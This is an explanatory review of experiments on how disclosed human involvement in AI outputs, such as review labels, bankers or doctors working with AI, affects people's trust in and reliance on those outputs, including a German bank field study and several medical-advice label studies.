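# How Perceived Human Involvement Changes Trust in AI Outputs

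## Trust, reliance and what it means to calibrate them

Organisations that give the public AI-written answers often state what part a person played in them. Researchers call any such statement a disclosure, whether it is a label, small print or a sentence in a chat window. It gives users a reason to accept or doubt an output before they read it.

Suppose visitors to a pharmacy's website ask whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a blood pressure tablet, and an AI system gives them all the same three-sentence answer. Half of them also see the line "reviewed by a specialist" underneath, and this group feels surer of the answer and more of them act on it. The line has helped if the answer is right, but has led more people into a mistake if it is wrong. The pharmacy can't tell which has happened from the visitors' confidence.

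Trust here means an attitude, the user's expectation that an output or a tool will be right or helpful. Reliance is behaviour, which means accepting the output or acting on it. A visitor to a health website can distrust its advice and still follow it because the doctor's surgery is closed. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who wrote about the misuse and disuse of automation.

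Calibration is the match between how much users rely on a tool and how often it is right. People should rely more on a tool that is right 95% of the time than on one that is right 60% of the time. Ideally, they would also accept each tool's right outputs and reject its wrong ones, which is much harder. Irlenbusch (2026) points out in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that usage figures alone cannot establish calibration. Establishing it also requires knowing how often the tool is right.

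Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measures of reliance, although questionnaires cost less than watching what people do. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of automation and found that, on average, people who trusted a system more did not depend on it much more. When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of AI's hallucinations and shallow reasoning but still relied on it heavily, apparently because asking a human expert was socially harder.

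*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, reports a moderate correlation between trust and following the AI's advice (r = 0.425), with trust accounting for about 18% of the variation. Within each of the three experimental groups, however, the correlation was negative, though in one group it was too weak to distinguish from zero. The overall correlation can still be positive if groups with higher trust also follow the advice more often. The overall correlation is therefore a weak basis for predicting what any one person will do.

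### Why a rise in trust is not yet an improvement

In a hypothetical example, a tool answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users accept 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. The company then adds a label about human review, changes nothing else, and counts again how many right and wrong answers users accept.

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 (95%) | 79 (about 99%) |
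| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 (70%) | 16 (80%) |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 90 | 95 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 25 points | about 19 points |

Reliance has risen from 90 accepted answers to 95, which a company counting only these would call a success. Underreliance has nearly vanished, but overreliance has grown, and acceptance now depends less on whether the answer is right. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 18.75.

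Whether the label is harmful overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, users made 82 correct decisions before the label and 83 after it. With the label, they accepted three more right answers but also two more wrong ones. That is an improvement if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but not if accepting a wrong answer is more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The difference hardly matters for film recommendations, but with drug interactions, accepting a wrong answer could easily be a hundred times as harmful.

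Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this distinction into mathematics. They look only at cases where a person's own first judgment differs from the AI's recommendation, and define the reliance level as the probability that the person then goes with the AI:

γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ own judgment)

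They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. Call the ideal score R and the real score B. In between they place a third score, Rₘ: what the ideal decision-maker would achieve if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did, but could pick the best occasions for it. The difference R − Rₘ is the loss from relying too much or too little overall. The difference Rₘ − B is the loss from relying on the wrong items. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that combining human and AI could add over the better of the two alone, which puts different experiments on one scale.)

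The two losses call for different remedies. A person who underrates the tool may only need to learn how accurate it is, while a person who knows its accuracy but does not look closely at each answer needs a reason to think. A "Reviewed by a specialist" label that appears under every answer can at best help with the first problem. It can raise or lower people's reliance on the tool, and raising it may be right for users who would do worse on their own. But users cannot tell from the label which answers are wrong.

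*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI answers and found something close to the invented case. An added explanation written by a language model raised both trust and reliance, and was associated with poorer detection of the AI's errors.

### What "a person was involved" can mean

The pharmacy's line is a claim of human review, meaning that a person examined the output before the user received it. The value of that review depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker notices and corrects. If a specialist corrected 15 of the 20 wrong answers in the example, 95 of the 100 answers would be right, and users who accepted 95 would be largely justified. If the specialist skimmed all 100 and corrected none, only 80 would be right, but users would see the same line. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature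 reviews with compulsory human checkpoints, warns that a checkpoint people just click through produces only the appearance of oversight.

A person with the final say has more power than a reviewer, because they see the AI's output and decide what advice is given. A bank adviser, for example, may read a model's recommendation and either pass it on or replace it. This power can also make the advice worse, since an adviser can overrule a recommendation that was right. For such a role to be real, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks in its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, that the person review the decision before it takes effect, understand the system and have the authority to change the outcome. Occasional spot checks, having designed the system, and reviewing a decision only after a customer objects do not qualify. The guidance concerns automated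 decisions with significant effects on people, such as refusals of credit, so it does not govern a website's health tips, but it is a useful list of ways a human can be "involved" without affecting the result.

Statements about AI help in writing describe who wrote a text, not whether anyone checked it. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 (made without AI) to 5 (made entirely by AI). A document copied entirely from a language model gets a 5 regardless of any later human editing, so a text that two doctors corrected line by line can get the same rating as one that nobody read.

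Companies also promise that staff will supervise the whole system by monitoring the tool, looking into complaints and fixing faults. This may well improve the average answer over time, but it does not mean that anyone has read the answer on the user's screen.

Sometimes the human involved is the user, who may edit, override or ignore the tool's output. People value this control for its own sake. Irlenbusch cites experiments in which participants underused both human and AI agents that demonstrably outperformed them. This suggests that some apparent algorithm aversion (choosing human judgment over an algorithm that does as well or better) is reluctance to hand the decision to anyone. Being able to correct the output protects users only if they can spot the error, and a visitor asking about drug interactions usually lacks the knowledge to do so.

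### How the experiments work

In the basic design, researchers show the same text to randomly assigned groups under different labels and compare their responses. Because only the label varies, any difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the label. Including a group that sees no label is worth the extra expense, because it lets researchers tell whether "human" raised people's opinion of the text or "AI" lowered it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) included such a group among its 1,601 American participants, alongside groups who were told that the policy message came from an expert AI model or from a human expert.

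*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied both the true source of a text and its stated source. Researchers presented texts by people and texts by a language model, each under a "human" label and an "AI" label. Trust was highest for AI-written text labeled "human" (3.92) and lowest for human-written text labeled "AI" (3.56). Readers preferred the AI's texts and the "human" label, and the two effects were additive. The design separates the effect of the label from the quality of the writing, but it does not measure calibration, which requires some texts that the researchers know to be wrong.

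In January 2026, for *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 Americans each judge the logic of 32 news comments, half of them sound and half containing a fallacy such as an appeal to tradition. Each participant was assigned to one of five conditions: "human", "AI", "human with AI assistance", "AI with human assistance" or no label. Sound comments got similar ratings in all five conditions, averaging 3.84 out of 5, but the label made a large difference to how participants rated flawed comments.

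| Label on the flawed comment | Mean rating of its logic (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |

The gap between sound and flawed comments was roughly 1.4 points without a label and about half a point under "human". Participants who saw either of the two human-led labels also trusted the commenter more and spent about three minutes less on the task. This result resembles the invented example but is worse, because the label brought no gain on the sound comments to offset the loss on the flawed ones. The implications for the pharmacy are less clear. Of the five labels, "AI with human assistance" is the closest to "reviewed by a specialist", since participants took it to mean AI ideas that a human had refined, and it left them about as critical as no label did.

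All label experiments hold the text fixed, so they isolate the effect of believing that a person checked the answer and leave out any improvements a real review would have made. If a careful specialist had corrected the answers, a truthful label could raise reliance with good reason. Judging a label in use therefore also requires knowing what share of errors the reviewers catch.

Experiments also differ in what participants have to lose. In a vignette experiment, they judge a described situation instead of acting in a real one. Vignettes are cheap to run, and in medicine they are often the only ethical option, because researchers can include dangerous advice without endangering anyone. *But it sounded confident* used symptom scenarios in which a chatbot gave accurate or inaccurate advice. Participants generally recognised the accurate advice and often, but not always, spotted the inaccurate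 advice. A vignette can thus test whether people can tell good advice from bad, but not how they would act on it if they were ill.

Economists prefer to attach money to the choice of whether to rely on AI. Irlenbusch describes an experiment in which calling an algorithm "human-augmented" increased its use among participants on fixed pay. The result doesn't show whether they used it too much or too little. Judging that requires a standard, which Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) computed in *When Life Gives You AI*. Their participants could delegate predictions to AI systems in a simulated market that included some bad ones. Showing each system's accuracy improved calibration by leading people to pick better systems, but it did not change their overall reliance, measured by how much they delegated. Even participants with full information delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that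 were right 90% of the time, and this underreliance lost them around 20% on average compared with delegating everything. Field experiments give better evidence of everyday behaviour than these simplified laboratory markets because they observe people in their ordinary setting, but they depend on one platform or one workforce.

Researchers must also choose what to record. Ratings measure trust, and they can measure a form of calibration when participants rate correct and incorrect items separately, as they did in Nahar and colleagues' study. But Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, caution that satisfaction and self-reported confidence are poor guides to appropriate reliance. A basic behavioural measure is agreement, which is how often the user's final answer matches the AI's. Agreement overstates reliance because a user who already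 knew the answer will match a correct AI without being influenced by it.

Researchers usually measure reliance by having people answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It shows how often people switch when they began wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Good calibration requires high rates of both, and a label that merely increases deference will raise the first and lower the second. The procedure is somewhat unrealistic, since few people write down their own answer before consulting a website. Most of the 22 studies also used lay participants or crowd workers, and 7 simulated the AI.

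Conversation makes calibrating trust and reliance harder. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a chatbot's reply may be partly right, and that users absorb its framing over many turns without formally accepting anything. They suggest, among other things, planting errors and plotting how often users rely on outputs against how often those outputs are correct.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI assistant that was either always right or always wrong, and then answered again. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always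 right 38%, a difference the researchers do not treat as a real advantage for either. Like the participants without feedback, visitors to the pharmacy's website seldom find out whether the answer was right, let alone whether the specialist would have noticed a mistake.

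## Bank customers told that a banker had the final say

In autumn 2021, Yang, Bauer and colleagues tested a human-involvement label on customers in branches of one of Germany's largest savings banks, where the customers' choices had financial consequences. Their paper, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), compares customers who received investment advice from an AI with customers who learned that a banker had used the AI and kept the final say.

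The investment was a stranger's personal loan, a product the bank was thinking of offering. Customers saw seven facts about each loan, including the interest rate and the borrower's income, job and reason for borrowing. The loans were old ones from a peer-to-peer lending platform, so the researchers already knew who had repaid and could test whether customers distinguished good advice from bad or followed it regardless of quality.

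### How the bankers changed the AI's advice

The AI was a neural network trained on about 1.06 million past loans. It predicted defaults with 73% accuracy on loans outside its training data. It converted each prediction into a risk level from 1 to 7 and a recommendation to invest or decline, whichever had the higher expected payoff.

In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24, once on their own and once with the AI's risk level. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers could not simply copy it, and paid them for accuracy. Seeing the risk level raised the bankers' agreement with the AI's recommendations by about 12 percentage points, to 70%. The bankers did not simply follow the AI, since they still departed from its recommendations in three cases out of ten.

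The bankers' final recommendations were 3 points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise quality. Their figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2, so a modest loss is possible, but the large gain that a customer might expect from a banker's oversight is very unlikely.

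The researchers showed customers ten of the 24 loans, picked at random, with the advice bankers had given most often on each. They told customers that this advice came from one bank manager who had worked with an AI. The most common advice varies less than a single banker's advice. The last column below applies the study's payoff formula to a €100 investment. Customers who declined a loan kept their €100.

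| Loan | Borrower and purpose | Rate, term | Outcome | AI's advice (risk) | Banker-with-AI advice (risk) | €100 became |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-employed, business | 18.25%, 5 years | Repaid | Decline (6) | Decline (5) | €231 |
| 2 | Engineer, card debt | 7.26%, 3 years | Repaid | Invest (2) | Invest (2) | €123 |
| 3 | Salesperson, car | 5.32%, 3 years | Repaid | Invest (1) | Invest (1) | €117 |
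| 4 | Engineer, debt consolidation | 10.99%, 3 years | Repaid | Invest (3) | Invest (4) | €137 |
| 5 | Care worker, card debt | 9.99%, 3 years | Defaulted | Invest (3) | Invest (5) | €0 |
| 6 | Lorry driver, card debt | 21.99%, 5 years | Defaulted | Decline (6) | Decline (6) | €0 |
| 7 | Self-employed, debt consolidation | 15.41%, 5 years | Defaulted | Decline (5) | Decline (5) | €0 |
| 8 | Care worker, renovation | 19.99%, 3 years | Repaid | Invest (4) | Decline (5) | €173 |
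| 9 | Engineer, renovation | 15.99%, 5 years | Repaid | Decline (5) | Invest (4) | €210 |
| 10 | Team leader, card debt | 7.69%, 3 years | Repaid | Invest (2) | Invest (5) | €125 |

Each set of advice was right on seven of the ten loans. The bankers reversed the AI's advice twice, correctly on loan 9 and incorrectly on loan 8.

### What the customers did

Research assistants recruited 137 customers in two branches in October and November 2021. The analysis excluded seven who gave the same answer throughout, leaving 130. Each customer decided on all ten loans, saw the advice, and decided again. Customers did not risk their own savings. At least one in ten would win a lottery that paid real money based on one of their twenty decisions, so each decision had about a 1 in 200 chance of counting.

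Of the 130 customers, 45 received the AI's advice, labelled as coming from AI, and 42 received the bankers' advice, labelled as coming from a banker working with AI. The remaining 43 got the same bankers' advice with no mention of AI.

The AI and the bankers gave the same recommendation and risk level on only four loans (2, 3, 6 and 7), so these loans allow the cleanest comparison of the labels.

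| Share of decisions matching the advice, four loans | Before seeing it | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| Banker-with-AI label | 65.5% | 79.2% |

Yang and colleagues first report the 11-point gap after the advice. The "before" column shows that customers with the AI label agreed with the advice no more often after reading it than before. The same advice from a banker who had used the AI raised agreement by nearly 14 points.

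A regression that adjusts for customers' age, appetite for risk, first choices and day of visit estimates the effect of the banker at 15.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 25. It uses all ten loans but compares only customers who saw the same advice on the same loan. On the six loans where the advice differed, customers who saw the same advice also saw the same label, so those loans provide almost no information about the label's effect. The estimate therefore comes from the same four loans as the simple percentages.

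The advice was right on all four of those loans, so the field experiment shows that the banker reduced underreliance. Customers rejected right advice in about 21% of decisions with the banker, compared with 32% without. The experiment has no comparable measurement for wrong advice, so it is unclear whether the banker improved calibration or raised reliance in general.

Two further comparisons bear on why the banker made a difference. Customers who thought a banker had worked alone followed the advice 5.4 points more often than those who knew about the AI, a difference within the range of chance. Adding a banker to the AI also had a larger effect on loans that the adviser rated as risky (21.3 points) than on safer ones (9.4 points, not distinguishable from zero). But by the same logic as before, the risky estimate rests on loans 6 and 7, where the advice was to decline, and the safer one on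 loans 2 and 3, where it was to invest. Customers may rely on a banker when they are uncertain, or they may just take a banker's warning more seriously than a banker's encouragement.

### Unequal descriptions and a second experiment

The main comparison involves 87 people from two branches of one bank. Each made ten decisions, which helps, but ten decisions by the same person are not ten independent observations. The wide interval around the 15.5 points already accounts for this.

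The descriptions of the advisers are a more serious problem, because they differed in more than the presence of a banker. Both groups that knew about the AI read that it had identified 70% of defaulting borrowers in a test. Customers in the banker-with-AI group also read that the manager could add expertise "to provide a more accurate risk assessment", had a commission structure that rewarded advice in the customer's interest, and had no incentive to mislead them. Customers who believed these claims about quality and honesty had a good reason to follow the advice more closely.

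Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment in the summer of 2024 to address these points. They recruited 100 German speakers and kept 87, excluding ten who could not correctly name their adviser and three who answered carelessly. Participants made paid decisions on the same ten loans. This time everyone saw the bankers' advice, but for half of them it was labelled as coming from an AI. Both groups read that the adviser was right in about 70% of cases. The two descriptions were almost equally long and did not mention the commission.

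The effect also appeared in the online experiment, at about half the size. Participants followed 71% of the recommendations under the banker-with-AI label and 65% under the AI label (p = 0.08), and the regression estimate was 7.1 points, with an interval of about 1 to 13. The difference from the bank's 15.5 points could be chance (p = 0.14). The reassuring sentences about commission may also have contributed to the effect in the branches, or people at home may care less about bankers than people visiting a bank do. The online experiment largely answers the objection about descriptions, since a plain statement of who decided was enough to change how often people followed the recommendations. It does much less to address the small sample, because it adds only 87 people.

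### Two routes to persuasion

Yang and colleagues use a theory from social psychology to explain the effect. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines "elaboration" as how carefully a person thinks about the arguments in a message. People with enough motivation and ability to do this take the "central route", weighing the arguments and changing their minds if the arguments hold up. People who lack either tend to take the "peripheral route", responding to a cue such as an expert or likeable source without examining the arguments.

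*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) illustrates the distinction. In the experiment, 145 students heard a recording in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. Some heard strong arguments with statistics, and others heard weak ones full of opinion and anecdote. Some believed that the recording drew on a report by a high-school class, and others believed that the report came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. When the exam was due the following year, and so would affect them, the students responded to the strength of the arguments, and the source made no significant difference. When the exam was ten years away, they responded to the source instead of the strength of the arguments.

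The central route requires ability as well as motivation. Bank customers with money at stake seem motivated, like the students facing next year's exam, but a customer who knows that a self-employed borrower earns €85,000 and pays 15.41% interest has little basis for predicting a default, and the advice came without reasons to evaluate. According to Petty and Cacioppo, even a highly motivated person may then have to rely on cues such as the credibility of the source.

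### Reassurance or evidence of quality

Yang and colleagues argue that the banker worked as an emotional cue of this kind. Customers didn't follow the combination of human and machine more than a banker alone, as they should have if they valued it for its accuracy. The online participants' guesses also count against the explanation that customers simply thought bankers were better than AI at judging loans. Before learning who their adviser was, these participants guessed that an AI would be right 69% of the time and a banker 65%.

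They did expect a banker using AI to do better, at 76%. This complicates the argument, but the researchers point out that everyone then read the same figure of 70%, and that participants' earlier guesses did not predict how far they followed the advice. Adjusting for those guesses barely changed the effect of the label.

The positive evidence for emotion comes from a questionnaire. Participants who had been unsure of their first choices felt more comfortable and content relying on a banker using AI than on an AI, a feeling known as emotional trust. Participants with more emotional trust also followed more of the advice. Greater emotional trust in the banker accounted for a rise of about 4 points in how much uncertain participants followed the advice (interval 0.5 to 7.6), but for no rise among confident participants. Yang and colleagues found no such pattern for cognitive trust, the belief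 that the adviser is knowledgeable, or for disappointment with the adviser's accuracy.

The evidence that emotional trust explains the label's effect is weak. Participants answered the trust questions after making their final choices, so following the advice may have made them comfortable with it, rather than comfort leading them to follow it. Answers to the three questions on cognitive trust were so inconsistent with one another that the researchers dropped one question, and a noisy measure in a group of 87 can easily miss a real effect. Accounting for emotional trust reduced the label's overall effect only from 7.1 points to 5.9, which leaves most of it unexplained. The explanation has also changed. In an earlier presentation of the project, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) described a different online experiment, with 300 participants, and attributed the effect to bankers' social influence.

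In Petty and Cacioppo's model, a peripheral cue can work either through feeling or through a simple inference that the message is valid. "A banker signed this off, so it's probably sound" is a belief about quality, but it is still peripheral because the customer hasn't examined the advice. The experiments support fairly well the claim that people followed the banker without having better reason to think the advice was right. It is plausible that they did so because they felt reassured, but this is much less certain.

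The preference for human advisers is also not fixed. The bank customers made their choices a year before ChatGPT appeared. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 participants in which some people discussed how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another person. They preferred the AI's advice, though neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. The result suggests that a banker's presence might matter less today, but it does not overturn the bank experiment, because a donation, unlike a loan, has no correct answer.

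### Were the customers better off?

According to a press release from HEC Paris, *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), customers who received the banker-with-AI advice "achieved better financial returns". This claim is based on an average increase of 44.92% in final payoffs compared with the AI label. That is a very large increase for a change of label, and the figure is misleading.

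Yang and colleagues compared the logarithm of the payoff plus one, rather than the payoff in euros. They found a difference of 0.371 and converted it into a percentage (e^0.371 − 1 ≈ 0.449). Adding one is necessary because a customer who invests in a defaulting loan gets nothing, and zero has no logarithm. But it also makes the result depend on the unit of currency. Chen and Roth (2022) prove in *Logs with zeros?* that when a treatment changes how often the outcome is zero, as the banker did here, an analyst can obtain an effect of any size by rescaling the outcome.

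A customer who heeds the warning about loan 6 keeps €100 instead of losing it. This counts as a gain of log(101) − log(1), or about 4.6, when measured in euros, but about 9.2 when measured in cents. For the risky loans alone, where the reported difference was 0.791, switching to cents would raise the gain from about 120% to nearly 400% without changing how much money anyone had.

The effect looks more modest in euros. On the four loans with identical advice, following the advice was worth about €60 more per loan than defying it, so a 15.5-point rise in following it would be worth about €9 on a €100 stake. That is still a good return from adding one sentence about a banker, but nobody gave bad advice on those four loans. Over all ten loans, following the bankers was worth only about €11 more per loan than defying them, so the same rise would be worth about €1.70.

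The advice was right on seven loans out of ten, but following it would have earned customers less than investing in every loan. A customer who always followed the bankers would have averaged €111 per loan, and one who always followed the AI €107, compared with €112 for investing in every loan. Across all three groups, customers' own first choices averaged €115, which fell to €111 after they saw the advice. This is probably mainly because both advisers told customers to decline loan 1, which more than doubled the investors' money.

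The logarithm hides this because it weights an avoided default far more heavily than a missed profit. Missing out on loan 1 cost €131, more than the €100 lost on a default, but on the log scale it counts for less than a fifth as much as the default.

A cautious saver may prefer €111 with fewer total losses to €115 with more. The advice also made payoffs less variable, with the standard deviation falling from €54 to €48. So the banker may well have improved customers' welfare compared with the AI label, particularly by getting them to avoid loans that defaulted, but 45% is not a credible estimate of the gain.

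### The same cue with bad advice

Yang and colleagues themselves warn against extending the benefit to settings where the AI is unreliable, because customers could then over-rely on poor advice. A little arithmetic shows where the benefit would run out. Suppose that a share *a* of the recommendations is right, and that a label raises following by *d* points on right and wrong recommendations alike. Since each choice is between investing and declining, the share of correct decisions changes by

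*d* × (2*a* − 1)

If *d* is 15.5 percentage points and 70% of the advice is right, the label raises the share of correct decisions customers make by about 6 points. If 50% of the advice is right, the label doesn't change that share, and if 30% is right, the label lowers it by about 6 points.

The assumption that people follow right and wrong advice alike may be too pessimistic, since customers might notice a terrible recommendation. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, tested how readily savers follow advice in different directions. It had 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, one aggressive and one conservative. Of the 81% who revised their portfolios, 95% moved towards the recommendation they saw, on average about halfway.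 The two groups ended up with different levels of risk but no detectable difference in their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference to how far people followed the advice.

No banker took part in the Korean experiment, so it shows only that people can be similarly willing to follow opposite advice, and that AI advice can influence people without a human beside it. In Germany, AI advice alone failed to do so on the four loans.

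The German online experiment offers a more direct hint. Yang and colleagues divided its results by risk and by participants' uncertainty, not by whether the advice was right, but the table of loans allows a rough check. All participants saw the bankers' advice, which rated six of the ten loans as risky (5 or above). Three of those six recommendations were right and three were wrong, and the banker-with-AI label raised following on them by 8.9 points. All four recommendations on the safer loans were right, and there the label raised following by 3.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, the label had a larger effect on the loans where half the advice was wrong, but with 87 participants, the difference between the two estimates may be no more than noise.

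## Medical advice and emotional support under different labels

Bank customers followed advice more often when a banker had the final say over an AI, but an experiment in medicine seems to show the reverse. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that people thought less of medical advice they believed a doctor had written with an AI than of advice they believed a doctor had written alone.

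The researchers ran two preregistered studies, meaning that they filed the design and planned analysis before collecting data. They recruited 2,280 participants at some point in 2023 or the first half of 2024. Everyone read the same four exchanges from a health platform, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. A third of the participants were told that a doctor had written the replies, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor working with AI had. ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted all the replies and a doctor had edited and checked them, so only the last group saw a true label.

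In the first study, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the replies on seven-point scales. The table shows the differences between labels as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

| Comparison | Reliability | Empathy | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's lead over AI | 0.28 | 0.27 | None detected |
| Doctor's lead over doctor with AI | 0.29 | 0.26 | None detected |
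| Gap between doctor with AI and AI | Under 0.08 | Under 0.08 | None detected |

These effects are small. An effect of 0.28 means that a random person who saw the doctor's label would give a higher reliability rating than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For the last row, Reis and colleagues report only that the t statistic was below 1. With 350 people in each group, that puts the observed gap under 0.08 and makes a true gap much above 0.2 unlikely. Telling people that a doctor had contributed to the AI's answer therefore made little or no difference to these ratings.

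The second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, found the same pattern. It also asked participants how willing they would be to follow the advice. They were less willing under both AI labels than under the doctor's label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. The article's main text does not compare the two AI labels with each other on this measure, so it is unclear whether a doctor's involvement made people more willing to follow an AI's advice.

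At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. Here the doctor's advantage disappeared: 19.3% saved the link to the doctors' platform, 18.5% the link to the chatbot and 22.9% the link to the chatbot whose replies a doctor reviewed. These differences could easily be due to chance. Saving a link shows curiosity more than reliance, but it was the only behavior the study measured, and it gives no sign that participants wanted to avoid the AI.

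Because a doctor had checked every reply, participants' lower willingness to follow the advice suggests underreliance. The studies included no wrong advice, so they can't show whether the doctor's label would have made people equally willing to follow a mistake. Participants also judged replies to somebody else's question and had nothing at stake themselves.

### Which baseline a label is compared with

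The headline results from the bank and from medicine do not contradict each other, because the first uses an AI alone as its baseline and the second uses a doctor alone. Suppose that 80% of patients would follow a doctor's advice, 70% would follow a doctor who used AI, and 60% would follow an AI. Involving AI then lowers the share by ten points compared with a doctor alone, and involving a doctor raises it by ten points compared with an AI alone.

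Both cases included a human, an AI and a human with AI, so the difference between them is still real. In the bank, the banker with AI did almost as well as the banker alone and much better than the AI alone. In medicine, the doctor with AI did about as well as the AI alone. This may be partly because the bank recorded choices, while Reis and colleagues mostly recorded ratings.

The wording probably matters too, because people may care less about whether a human took part than about who was in charge. The bank's customers read about a manager who used an AI and made the decision. In the second medical study, the correct description of the mixed source was "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor", which puts the chatbot first and makes the doctor an editor. Nahar and colleagues' readers judged flawed comments much less harshly when a mixed label put the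 human first. Reis and colleagues cite an experiment by Aoki (2021), in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more after being assured that humans would still make the decision.

Which comparison an organization needs depends on what it does now. A clinic whose doctors write their own replies, but which is considering having an AI draft them, should compare the doctor alone with the doctor using AI. It should expect a small loss of trust if it tells patients. The pharmacy website from earlier already publishes AI answers and is deciding whether to pay a specialist to review them, so it should compare AI alone with AI plus review. The medical ratings suggest no gain from the review label, while the bank's results suggest a substantial one. Review might still be worth paying for because it removes errors. A health service replacing a nurse's phone line with a chatbot should compare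 human with AI and can ignore the mixed label.

None of these comparisons shows what would happen if a company that has said nothing about authorship began disclosing it. Measuring that would require a group that sees no label, which Reis and colleagues did not include.

### What the doctor uses the AI for

The same team included such a baseline in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, January 2025), which examined views of doctors instead of advice. In the study, 1,276 US adults looked at invented advertisements for family doctors. One version did not mention AI, and the others mentioned that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

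Any mention of AI lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 out of 5 to 3.32 for administrative AI (0.28 standard deviations), 3.16 for diagnostic AI (0.40) and 3.15 for AI in treatment (0.41). It is surprising that administrative AI made the doctor seem less empathetic, since it could leave more time for patients. But an advertisement is an unusual place to disclose AI use. A doctor who advertises AI appears to consider it a selling point, and readers who see one line about AI and nothing about how the doctor works have to guess the rest.

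*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two vignette experiments in which people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, which the researchers call descriptive support. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before making the final decision.

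In the first experiment, run in March and April 2025, 489 participants trusted the doctor's decision about as much with descriptive AI (5.37 out of 7) as without any AI (5.28). Trust was lower when the AI had suggested a diagnosis (5.00). Many participants wrote that they feared the suggestion would sway the doctor, and some proposed that the doctor reach a diagnosis before looking at the AI's. The researchers tested that idea with 570 people between June and October 2025.

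| How the doctor worked | Trust in the decision (of 7) | Willingness to follow the advice (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Looked at the images and the AI's highlights together | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Assessed the images first, then saw the AI's highlights | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Looked at the images and the AI's diagnosis together | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Assessed the images first, then saw the AI's diagnosis | 5.35 | 5.67 |

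People trusted a doctor who used descriptive AI more than a doctor who used no AI, so AI does not always make people trust doctors less. Trust fell only when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis alongside the images. It was about half a point higher when the doctor formed an opinion first, although the doctor, the AI and the person with the final say were the same in both cases.

This preference is related to accuracy. Schaffernak and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to make their own assessment before seeing it. Participants were therefore responding to a feature of the workflow that can protect them, which is better than responding only to a doctor's presence. But the vignettes never stated what the AI had found or whether it was right, so participants could not distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

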